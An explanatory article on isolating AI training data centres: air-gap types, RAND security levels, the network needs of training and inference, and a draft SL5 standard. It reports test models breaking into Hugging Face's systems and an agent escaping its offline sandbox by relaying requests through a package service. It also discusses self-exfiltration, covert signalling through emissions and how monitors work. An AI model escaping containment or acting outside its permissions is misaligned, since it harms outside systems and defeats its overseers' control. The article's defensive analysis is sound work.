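# Air-gapping AI training sites and containing AI systems that are already online

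## What air-gapping means and what it is meant to prevent

An air gap is the absence of any network path between a computer system and outside networks. Data can cross it only on physical media that a person carries. Looser definitions also allow a device that passes data in only one direction. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use air gaps to protect their most secret networks, and some operators of power plants and factories use them too. In the 2020s, security researchers began to propose air gaps for the data centres that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

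Air-gapping AI training sites was first proposed to stop spies from copying an expensive model and running it themselves. By 2025 its advocates also wanted to contain the models themselves. That purpose became more pressing in July 2026 when, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models the company was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A developer can wholly or partly isolate a training site, but not a model that answers the public or works on the live web, because those uses require a connection.

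### Weights, training, inference and agents

The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that a finished model could produce about 750 words for less than half a cent. These prices are out of date, but weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than training it, and a thief avoids the training cost.

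Training is the computation that sets a model's weights. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text and other data, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs from it. Developers run inference for paying customers and their own staff, and also during training, because the model has to run to attempt tasks.

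Many of those attempts involve an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers usually confine an agent to a sandbox, a software environment (often a virtual computer) that limits what the agent's commands can access. Training therefore now includes long stretches in which a model that is still being trained issues commands to real software.

All this happens in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips. A data centre's outside connections bring in datasets and software, let engineers in other cities log in, and carry out the readings staff use to check whether a run is healthy. If the site also serves customers, the connections bring in their questions and take back the answers. Other data can travel over any of these connections too. Isolating a data centre also doesn't protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. Thiergart (2025) noted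 in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres and weights, that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

### Degrees of isolation

CISA (2020), the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an air gap as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data "only manually, under human control". Waterfall Security's *Cross Domain Solutions eBook* (2025), a vendor's guide to linking sensitive networks, describes the traditional air gap as having no online connection of any kind, but warns that people now also use the term for networks with an indirect connection to the internet. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "air-gapped" alone what data can still enter or leave a site.

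The least restrictive arrangement is an open connection, where any machine inside the site can contact any address outside it. A firewall with an allowlist is more restrictive because it blocks all traffic except to and from named destinations. Such a site is restricted but not air-gapped, because data still flows both ways over a live link and the protection depends on how well the list is chosen.

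In a still tighter arrangement, at least from the model's side, the agent's sandbox has no internet access but some supporting services do. Machines next to the sandbox supply software packages, look up addresses or collect logs, and some of them need the internet to do this.

A one-way link removes the two-way path. It is usually a data diode, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its glossary entry *Data Diode* as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The phrase "one-way link" covers two very different protections, depending on which way the diode points. A diode pointing inward can deliver datasets and updates without letting anything back out, while one pointing outward can send logs and alarms to a monitoring team that cannot reply through it.

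A fully air-gapped site has no network link to the outside, so people physically carry all data in and out. Waterfall Security counts brand-new computers, along with USB sticks and laptops, among the ways data enters an isolated network.

Switching off a model's internet access does not air-gap the site, as OpenAI's experience in the spring of 2026 shows. The company was training a research model in sandboxes, many of which had internet access switched off. Agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach Artifactory, a package service that it hosted on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to download the packages. In late May, an agent in a sandbox with no internet connection of its own got online by having Artifactory send requests to outside addresses.

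Calling a site air-gapped means that the model's sandbox cannot reach any machine outside the site, either directly or through other machines. A description of the model's own access is not enough to establish this, because it covers only one machine.

OpenAI later announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had decided to stop its most advanced models from using the internet during training, a decision also reported in Campbell (2026), *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* relays the company's statement that the system is not completely separate from outside networks, because running and monitoring experiments requires some connections. The policy therefore falls in the middle of the scale, since the model has no internet access but the systems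 around it have some.

### Three dangers

People who argue for isolation have three different dangers in mind, and a measure that deals with one may do nothing about another.

The oldest worry is that outsiders will steal the weights. RAND counted 38 routes an attacker might use, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. Thiergart points out that a thief can strip out the safety training the developer added, and that the developer then has no say over who uses the model or for what. None of this applies to models whose weights the developer has published. Someone stealing weights over the network needs a way in and a connection out with enough bandwidth to move them, since the weights of a leading model run to terabytes. Isolation helps most against this kind of theft. It does much less to protect the ideas behind a model. RAND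 observes that the design is small enough for an engineer to leave with it memorized, and Thiergart makes a similar point about "algorithmic secrets" that may amount to a few lines of code.

A saboteur, unlike a thief, wants to get something into the site, such as corrupted training data, tampered software or a direct change to the weights. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more tempting as AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, because a rival state might then gain a lasting lead by setting a competitor back for weeks or months. This forecast depends on research speeding up as sharply as she thinks it will. She also points out that sabotage that only makes a model somewhat worse is very hard to notice, which is true even if research doesn't speed up that much. Sabotage also needs little bandwidth and may arrive through a routine data transfer. Developers gather much of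 their training data from public sources, and if someone has planted bad data there, a drive will carry it across an air gap just as a cable would.

The remaining danger comes from the model itself. An agent may act on outside systems without permission, or copy its own weights to a machine that the developer does not control. Thiergart proposes treating such models as a new kind of insider threat. The comparison is apt mainly because the model starts inside the network, and defences that look for intruders are not designed to catch it. To copy itself out, a model has to move as much data as a thief stealing the weights would, but it can attack someone else's computers by sending only small requests. A cap on outgoing data could therefore make self-copying impractically slow and still allow an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

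The table sets the degrees of isolation against the dangers, on the assumption that the equipment works as its makers intended.

| Degree of isolation | Outsiders stealing weights | Outsiders sabotaging training | Model acting outside or copying itself out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open connection | No help | No help | No help |
| Firewall with an allowlist | Fewer ways in and out; a listed destination can still carry data | Fewer ways in; listed suppliers remain a route | Blocks direct contact with unlisted systems; a listed service may pass requests on |
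| No internet for the model, some for supporting services | Little help, since the services and staff accounts stay within reach | Little help, for the same reason | Works until a supporting service relays the model's traffic |
| One-way link, inward | Strong: no network path out | Weak: the link delivers whatever the sender puts on it | Strong: the model can receive but not send |
| One-way link, outward | Weak if the link is fast, though a thief cannot send commands through it | Strong against remote tampering | Partial: the model can send data but never sees a reply |
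| Full air gap | Strong; insiders, carried media and break-ins remain | Removes remote tampering; carried data, software and hardware remain | Strong; carried media and persuadable staff remain |

Protection in the sabotage column improves least as isolation tightens. A training site has to take in data and software from outside, so even with no network connections, its defence depends on inspecting what people bring in. Protection is also uneven in the row for the offline model with online services. Developers adopt that arrangement to contain the model, and it does very little against a foreign intelligence service, which would target the services.

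Thiergart thinks no system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than humans. In her view, strong containment would still stop such a model from copying itself out immediately, which would give people time to find something better.

### From classified networks to AI

Air gaps come from two older fields. Governments built separate networks for classified information, with no cable connecting them to ordinary networks. Operators of industrial plants similarly isolated the computers that run turbines, pumps and valves, where an intruder could cause physical damage. NIST's definition of a data diode comes from its guide to securing such equipment.

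Both fields learned that people and their devices keep crossing the gap. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010. It reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on infected USB drives and damaged centrifuges there, although the plant's control systems were not on the internet. RAND notes that Stuxnet used at least four vulnerabilities that the software's makers did not know about. That is a large number for one operation and a fair sign of the resources a state will commit to a target it cares about.

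Stuxnet is not the only malware known to have targeted air-gapped networks. RAND cites a survey in which the security company ESET identified 17 families of malware, over 15 years, built to reach such networks through USB devices. All were suspected of having links to states, and many went undetected for years. Almost half could receive instructions as well as send out data, so their operators could communicate, slowly, in both directions with a supposedly unreachable machine.

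Isolated networks also leak without any attacker. Many classified networks automatically test whether they can contact the internet from inside, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on such networks about 300 times a year. This figure comes from a single person and doesn't include how much data got out or how long each lapse lasted. Still, the owners of these networks take isolation about as seriously as anyone does.

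RAND brought this experience to AI. The idea of training frontier models on isolated networks, in the form that developers and governments now discuss, goes back to its 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed some 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class:

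- SL1 can probably stop amateurs.
- SL2 can probably stop most professional but opportunistic attackers, who put in moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, of the sort that the top states can run more than 100 times a year.
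- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

In RAND's scheme, isolation increases with the security level. At SL3, an isolated network is one of several ways to give engineers free use of the weights. At SL4, the weights are kept in a physically separate setup with a few tightly managed connections. RAND calls for a "completely isolated network" only at SL5, and expects training and at least part of research to take place on it. Even then, up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave after review, and RAND would approve outside connections for uses critical to production. RAND judged that standard methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, so for models in service it proposed keeping the weights inside special tamper-proof hardware that did not yet exist.

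RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND tried to set its benchmarks at a reasonable middle point and says they are not a standard.

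RAND's security levels also address only theft. RAND left sabotage outside its scope, and none of its 38 routes begins with a model acting on its own initiative. Meeting SL5 would still hinder saboteurs and a misbehaving model, though mostly as a side effect. In one test that RAND requires from SL4 upwards, software placed beside the weights tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. This resembles a model trying to escape, but the test is meant to find leaks through which a thief could take the weights.

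Thiergart put all three dangers under the same heading in a talk a year later. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that set out to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. A draft SL5 standard now exists. In May 2025, she informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps trying parts of SL4. One of the unsolved problems she listed was whether an SL5 site could keep running models for users or would have to close itself off completely.

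## What training and inference need from a network

Before isolating a site, a developer has to know what each connection carries, because cutting a connection stops the work that depends on it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides an AI data centre into a computing zone, a data storage zone, a management zone for the administrators' tools, and an access zone that links the other three to outside networks. The access zone checks the identity of anyone who logs in. It also holds a gateway for users' questions and a data transfer node, a machine that moves large files in and out quickly.

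Guo and Tomlinson don't quantify this traffic. The volumes below are estimates based on typical file sizes and could be off by a factor of ten.

### What a training site sends and receives

Pretraining uses more data than any later stage, but it can run without an outside connection because the developer collects the data beforehand. A text collection of 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), at about four bytes each, would take up 80 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives. Images and video need far more room, and Guo and Tomlinson describe storage systems for petabytes (thousands of terabytes) and beyond. Drives may still be the faster way to deliver that much data, because a petabyte takes about nine days to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second link at full speed.

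Once the run is under way, the heavy traffic is between the chips, which constantly exchange corrections to the weights over purpose-built internal networks. Some developers spread a run over several data centres, which then need permanent fast links to each other, but not to the internet.

Guo and Tomlinson write that training often relies on data streaming in from outside in real time. Their examples are fraud detection and recommendation engines, where the operator keeps updating the model as new data arrives. A language model pretrained on a stored dataset does not need live data.

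A training site also runs a lot of third-party software. New packages and updates amount to gigabytes at a time, so the site can keep its own stock and refresh it from a drive. The stock has to hold the packages itself. OpenAI's Artifactory fetched them from the internet on request, and an agent used this to get out. A day's delay gives staff time to inspect what they bring in. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, through a malicious package called torchtriton. Urgent security fixes shouldn't wait a day, because although outside attackers can't reach an isolated machine over a network, a model running on it might exploit a known flaw before the fix arrives.

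Reinforcement learning with tools needs replies within seconds, because the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the one before. A daily delivery is too slow. However, many tasks need nothing from outside. A maths problem with a known answer needs only software to check it, and a programming exercise needs a sandbox and some packages. Web research needs web pages, but these can come from a stored copy.

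ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that training and most testing do not need the live internet. The company's agents still have browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but none of these connect to the live web. OpenAI announced this three weeks after it resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, so it had little experience with the full arrangement. But it has a commercial reason to get this right, because it is building models for agents that browse the web and run applications.

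Logs and metrics go the other way, from the site to the people who monitor it. An engineer studying last week's run loses little if the records arrive on a drive the next morning, but alarms need a faster route than a courier, who could take a day to deliver them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) allows the company 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

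An outward-pointing data diode would get the alarm out in time, but it lets nothing back in, so somebody at the site would have to stop the run. The monitoring needs no outside connection because it is done largely by other models that check the monitored model's actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. A site with enough chips and its own response team could handle both monitoring and response on site.

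Staff access is the hardest training connection to give up. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) relays a post by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who said that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which models train. Staff can carry a finished environment in on a drive, but an unfinished one goes back and forth as its author finds mistakes. Ten corrections that take an afternoon over a live link would take ten days by daily courier.

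Breakdowns need quick attention too. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. Administrators can often restart or repair a server remotely through a small management processor on its main circuit board. These processors have their own network, so a developer that cuts the main connection but leaves the management network reachable from outside hasn't isolated the site.

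Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that an air gap would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres, in places such as Iowa. InfoCom reports that he also doubted the security gain would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. His first point is a little too strong, because a developer could extend the isolated network to a secured office in another city, much as governments connect many buildings to one classified network. Researchers would still have to work in that office, on machines with no internet, and some would no doubt leave for other jobs.

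Checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, require almost no outside connection. Training software writes them often to storage at the same site, so that a run can resume after a failure. A copy has to leave only when the developer wants a backup elsewhere or is ready to put the model into service. That copy is terabytes in size, but the transfer can wait for days, and people can carry it under guard. If checkpoints always leave this way, nobody has a legitimate reason to send terabytes out over the network, and the developer can set a low cap on outgoing data.

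Outside evaluators are a newer demand on the network. *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and staff of Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026. OpenAI gave them code, monitoring settings and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let METR see internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

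Documents and scores can travel on a drive, and interviews can happen in person. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. At an isolated site, those evaluators would need desks on the same isolated network as the staff. An evaluator who prefers to test a model from its own office needs a network link that returns the model's answers live, as a customer does.

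| Training need | Direction | Rough volume | Tolerable delay | Would a daily transfer on physical media do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | In | Tens of terabytes for text; petabytes with video | Weeks | Yes |
| Software packages | In | Gigabytes a day | A day or more; hours for urgent security fixes | Yes, apart from urgent fixes |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Both | Kilobytes to megabytes per step | Seconds | No, but a local copy of what the tools reach can replace the connection |
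| Logs and metrics | Out | Megabytes a day for summaries; up to terabytes for full records | Minutes for alarms; days for the rest | Yes for records, no for alarms |
| Staff access | Both | Megabytes to gigabytes per person per day | Seconds while someone is working | No, but staff can work on the isolated network |
| Saved copies of the model | Out, and seldom | Terabytes per copy | Days | Yes |
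| Outside evaluators | Both | Megabytes to gigabytes per review | Days for documents; seconds for live tests | Yes for documents; live tests need evaluators on the isolated network |

### What inference sends and receives

A public AI service moves little data per request (a 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes), but it needs a permanent connection. Its input doesn't exist until users type it, which they do at unpredictable times throughout the day and night, and they then wait for the reply. The operator therefore can't collect requests and open the link once a day. A pretraining run, by contrast, has all its input before it starts, produces mainly a set of weights, and has no customer waiting for the next step.

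The same difference affects where companies build data centers. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, explains that running inference near users makes it faster and saves bandwidth, while training depends far less on location. A training run therefore loses little performance at a remote, isolated site, though its researchers may mind the distance.

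Some inference jobs don't need immediate answers. A company that wants summaries of a million archived letters could hand over a drive in the morning and collect the results later. Other services need connections beyond the one to the user. Guo and Tomlinson describe retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches company documents or a live database and gives the model what it finds before the model answers. If the database belongs to the customer and changes by the minute, the operator also needs a live link to the database.

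An agent that browses or acts needs a connection to whatever it acts on. It reads a page, chooses a link, reads the next page and perhaps fills in a form, and each step depends on the previous reply. Its operator can restrict it to an allowlist of destinations, but disconnecting it entirely would make it useless. A model can learn how to book a seat from a stored copy of an airline's website, but it needs the live site to make the booking.

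Internal deployment is less clear-cut. Agents that work for a developer's own staff mostly need the company's code, documents and computing clusters, and could in principle do without the public internet. In practice, a company's internal systems may include services that other firms host. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, for instance, that Anthropic used its staff's messages on Slack, an outside company's messaging service, to measure how much of its research Claude performs. This shows that work inside a company can leave records on another firm's computers, though it doesn't establish what Anthropic's agents can reach.

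A customer's own offline installation has the simplest network needs. The weights arrive once, on a drive if necessary, and the model then runs on the customer's machines with no link to the developer. Guo and Tomlinson count local use among the advantages of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some governments want to run closed models locally too, so the developer has to trust someone else's site with its weights. With either kind of model, the customer gets new versions only when someone brings them, and the developer can't see how people use the model.

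| Inference workload | Direction | Rough volume | Tolerable delay | Would a daily transfer on physical media do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Both | Kilobytes per text answer; terabytes a day for a billion answers | Seconds | No |
| Internal deployment | Both, mostly within the company's network | Gigabytes to terabytes a day | Seconds | No |
| Agent that browses or acts | Both | Kilobytes to megabytes per step | Seconds | No |
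| Customer's offline installation | In | Gigabytes to terabytes per new version | Weeks | Yes |

### Inference inside training

Because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, it has become much harder for developers to isolate their training sites and leave their inference sites connected. That arrangement would be a natural choice based on the two tables, and it would have worked fairly well when training meant pretraining.

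Each attempt at a task is ordinary inference, with tool calls if the task requires them. After every round of attempts, the training machines update the weights and send them to the inference machines. They may have to send terabytes of weights many times during a run. A developer therefore can't put an air gap between the training machines and the inference machines that serve them. Any air gap has to enclose both, so the isolated site will contain a model that issues commands.

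OpenAI faced this problem after the break-in at Hugging Face. It paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August 2026, a significant number of workloads involving Astra, its most capable new model at the time, were still on hold. Those workloads needed stronger sandboxes and other changes before they could resume, even with the outside connection cut.

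Models inside a training site may also be less predictable than those the public uses. OpenAI points out that a model in development may not have completed its safety and alignment training. It can still have the same tools as a finished model.

Sources disagree about how much of the world's AI computing goes to inference, and Brookings compares three assessments. In August 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, called the direction unclear, since strong demand might also lead developers to train larger models. McKinsey, a consultancy, projected in December 2025 that inference would not overtake training until 2027. The International Energy Agency wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference". These assessments don't establish how much inference takes place inside training sites. During reinforcement learning,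 a model runs inference to produce the attempts it is trained on, so this computing could be counted as either inference or training. Brookings describes development facilities as places for "not only training but also inference for research".

Internal deployment also blurs the line, because it brings unreleased models into a company's everyday systems. The best public figures come from Anthropic, which said on 17 September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Software screened each action before it took effect. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, an average of about 370 a second, and the software blocked roughly one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total.

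These are Anthropic's own counts, and they don't show how many of the agents ran unreleased models or could reach the internet. But 370 decisions a second is too many for couriers to carry across a gap or for people to approve individually, which rules out those ways of isolating the work. Mint adds that a separate system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and that about 50 of these transcripts reach a human. Anyone who isolates a platform like this has to put the agents, the systems they work on and the screening software on the same side of the gap.

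OpenAI treats internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning as its highest-risk workloads because both can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. Until the summer of 2026, its monitoring concentrated on these workloads and did not cover all other runs that used tools. Research inference outside the two categories could therefore have tools and network access without that monitoring. An inventory with only "training" and "deployment" categories could easily miss it.

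### Sorting the workloads

A more reliable method is to list a workload's connections and identify what is at the other end of each. OpenAI's August exercise is a useful model because stopping everything and restoring one workload at a time reveals undocumented connections. Workloads fall into three groups according to what they connect to.

A workload **can be disconnected now** if everything it needs from outside already exists as a file and nobody outside needs its results before the next delivery. Pretraining on stored data, routine checkpointing, tests that use a fixed set of questions, and a customer's own offline installation all qualify.

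Some workloads **can be disconnected with a substitute**. They need replies while they run, but the developer can supply those replies from inside the site. For reinforcement learning on web tasks, the substitute is a stored copy of the web, and for software installation it is a local stock of packages. Researchers, evaluators and the people who answer alarms need workstations on the isolated network. The developer should build the substitute before cutting the connection, because otherwise staff who can't do their work will look for a way around the air gap.

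Some workloads **cannot be disconnected** because a person outside is waiting for an answer, or because the workload has to read or change the current state of an outside system. These include services offered to the public and agents that book, buy or send messages for their users.

A workload that needs several connections should be classified by the most demanding one, unless the developer can split the workload. Internal deployment will usually need splitting. Agents that write and test code can move to an isolated copy of the company's software, along with the screening system. An agent that answers customers' emails has to stay online, and it shouldn't share a network with the agents that moved.

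## Building a training site with no outside connection

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a site for the workloads a developer can disconnect, in enough detail for the developer to start planning one. It is version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, dated March 2026. The Task Force is a non-profit whose technical track has about 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI developers, government specialists and data centre operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

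Six months is too short to put up a shielded building or design a chip, so version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds or changes. A developer that did everything in version 0.1 would still not have an SL5 site, because most of the ordinary controls have to come from existing rules for high-security government systems.

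Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with about 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion, and years to work. Their typical defender is a developer close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a developer's best models to earn more by doing research inside the company than by serving customers, so a site that can't serve the public could still pay for itself. A developer that depends on subscriptions also needs a second, connected set of computers for its customers, and if those computers hold the same weights, a thief will target them instead. Each developer decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection.

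### An outer network and an inner one

The outer layer is the SL5 network, which has no connection to any outside network. Researchers do their daily work on it, and less sensitive models run there. It contains weight enclaves, which hold the protected weights and every machine that uses them directly. Training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) all take place in an enclave. This arrangement puts the training machines and the inference machines that serve them on the same side of the boundary, which deals with the problem that reinforcement learning creates.

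People and programs on the outer network can send questions to a model in an enclave and get answers back, but they can't open the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also call the enclaves air-gapped, which is a loose use of the term because code goes in and answers come out over a network link. At this inner boundary, a hardware cap on outgoing data protects the weights by making it impractically slow to copy a whole model out.

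Machines inside an enclave run only programs that someone has tested and cryptographically signed. The signature is a mark that the machine can check and that nobody can forge without a secret key. An intruder or rogue employee therefore can't run their own tools in the enclave, where the weights are kept.

The same rule slows research because it forbids interactive coding in the enclave. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model gave a strange answer. At most companies, she would open a session on a machine that holds the model and try one thing after another. At an SL5 site, she writes a program on the outer network, has it tested and signed, sends it into the enclave and waits for the result. If she makes a typing error, she has to repeat the process. The draft sets no time limit for approval, and if a developer took a day to approve each program, this would badly slow its interpretability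 work, some of which is safety research.

The outer network has looser rules. People there can try out code that has not been through full human review. Research experiments that a protected model writes and launches itself also run there, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges.

Even when each program is signed separately, approved operations can leak data if they run in a certain order. For example, one might copy a block of memory and another might send a block out, and each has a legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two ways to prevent it. The chip's built-in software can check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, engineers can merge many small operations into one larger program and verify that it doesn't leak data. The draft leaves open whether either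 method can handle real training and interpretability work.

### Links between sites

The outer network can extend over several facilities, including offices in other cities. All traffic between them passes through two successive encryption devices made by different companies, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls its "Rule of Two". If one device has a flaw or a hidden back door, the other's encryption still protects the data from someone who taps the cable. Both devices need US government validation for cryptographic equipment, at level 3 or above. Government contractors can buy devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, and Thiergart and colleagues would prefer these if the government cooperates.

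A cable that carries traffic from an enclave out of the shielded area also has to run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if the data is encrypted. Ordinary US facilities for secret work need such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

An air gap that spans two cities depends on encryption, because the cable between them crosses ground the developer can't guard. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series. They list this among their three most important open questions.

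Enclaves are more tightly restricted. Each has to be in a single facility, and no network link may join one enclave directly to another. The draft doesn't specify whether an enclave needs its own building or a separate room or rack would be enough. A developer can have several enclaves in different places, but any transfer too large for the outbound cap has to be made on encrypted drives.

Having no outside connection is a serious problem for developers who spread a training run over several data centres, because the chips have to exchange gradients, their corrections to the weights, at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, a daily courier arrives only once every 8,640 steps. Each site would have to train its own copy of the model for a day and then merge its changes with those from the other sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a version of this, which they label speculative, in which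 several sites share a reinforcement learning run and exchange gradients on drives once a day.

Reinforcement learning seems the better candidate for training over several sites, because much of the computing goes into attempts at tasks, which each site can run by itself. But for most of the day each site would use a model that lacked what the other sites had learned, and the draft contains no evidence that the merged model would be as good. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training over several sites may be infeasible under their rules, and ask for other ideas. For now, a developer should plan on one site big enough for the whole run, which is hard where electricity is scarce.

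### Walls and shielding

The rules for buildings come from Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, which governs the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. Every machine and workstation on the SL5 network must be in such a room, which the draft calls a Red Zone. Its walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must be shielded and impossible to open. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

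A Red Zone also needs protection against eavesdropping. Computers give off radio waves and draw power in patterns that can reveal what they are processing, so the zone needs radio shielding and its own power filtering. The racks that hold protected models need a second layer of shielding, specified to weaken signals by 100 decibels (a factor of ten billion in power) over a wide range of frequencies, though Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether the racks need to meet the full specification. They add that an advanced model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send messages.

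A developer that only wants to prevent the theft of weights and encryption keys can adopt less of the directive than one that also wants to stop sabotage, the theft of research ideas or a misbehaving model. For example, it doesn't need soundproof walls, which protect conversations about new training methods, because weights are too large to read aloud.

In government, an outside authority accredits these rooms, but under the draft the developer's own chief security officer or site manager does it. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because a company that has paid for a site and wants to start training has an interest in approving it.

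### Vetting staff and making them work in pairs

The draft sorts all jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. Staff in the middle have to report foreign contacts, those above them also have to give notice of travel, and custodians also accept restrictions that last after they leave. The company screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

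Any operation on protected weights needs the approval of two people, at least one of them a custodian. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them. Two authorised people must also be present in a Red Zone at all times. These rules are meant to stop a single employee who has been bribed, blackmailed or planted. They don't help much if two colleagues collude, although rotating the pairs makes collusion harder.

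Vetting is probably the weakest of the staff measures, because a private company can use only the records the law lets it see. A spy with a clean public record and well-rehearsed references could pass. Thiergart and colleagues say their scheme is the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, but that it may not be enough against the attackers they describe. The draft lists three ways a developer could get help, without choosing among them: classified contracts, an agreement to share information, or a law from Congress giving companies new powers.

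Two narrower issues could cause trouble sooner. The draft has no settled way to screen employees who are not US citizens, and its requirements for monitoring staff may conflict with privacy law in California and Illinois. A conflict with California law would be a large problem because the draft's example of a remote office is in San Francisco.

### Whether researchers would have to move

The buildings and staff rules that an air gap requires place a burden on the people who work there. Steven Adler objected that research teams would have to move to the data centres, and InfoCom reports that he doubted the gain was worth it to a company acting alone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* dates his objection to October 2026.

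The draft, published seven months before he spoke, already provides for remote offices, so only the people who maintain and guard the machines would have to be on site.

A remote office lets researchers work away from the data centre, but it has to meet every SL5 requirement that the data centre meets, including the building rules. Researchers there would have no wireless devices. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing from Red Zones, so they couldn't hold a video call with the data centre from their desks.

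The access rule is a bigger obstacle. Only custodians, the highest of the five levels, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Since every workstation on the network is in a Red Zone, a developer would have to vet nearly all its researchers as custodians or have custodians escort the rest all day. Neither is realistic for a company with thousands of researchers, and making nearly everyone a custodian would also defeat the purpose of having five levels. A later version will probably need a less strict rule for offices that contain no enclave.

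The remote office also relies on the long-distance links whose security Thiergart and colleagues question. If such links can't be made safe, Adler would be right, and researchers would have to work next to the machines.

His doubt about the gain also remains. The draft doesn't estimate the cost or weigh it against the benefit. Whether acting alone is worthwhile depends on the danger. Protecting weights from spies is worth less if a rival's equally good model is easy to steal, but keeping one's own agents from breaking into other companies is worth the same whatever rivals do.

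### Hardware and data that come in

An isolated site still buys everything it uses from outsiders, so the draft has rules for suppliers. The developer keeps an inventory of them, ranked by how much damage each could do, and writes its security requirements into their contracts and those of their subcontractors. It checks parts for counterfeits and tampering with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and at intervals afterwards. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, it tests a sample to confirm that their security features work.

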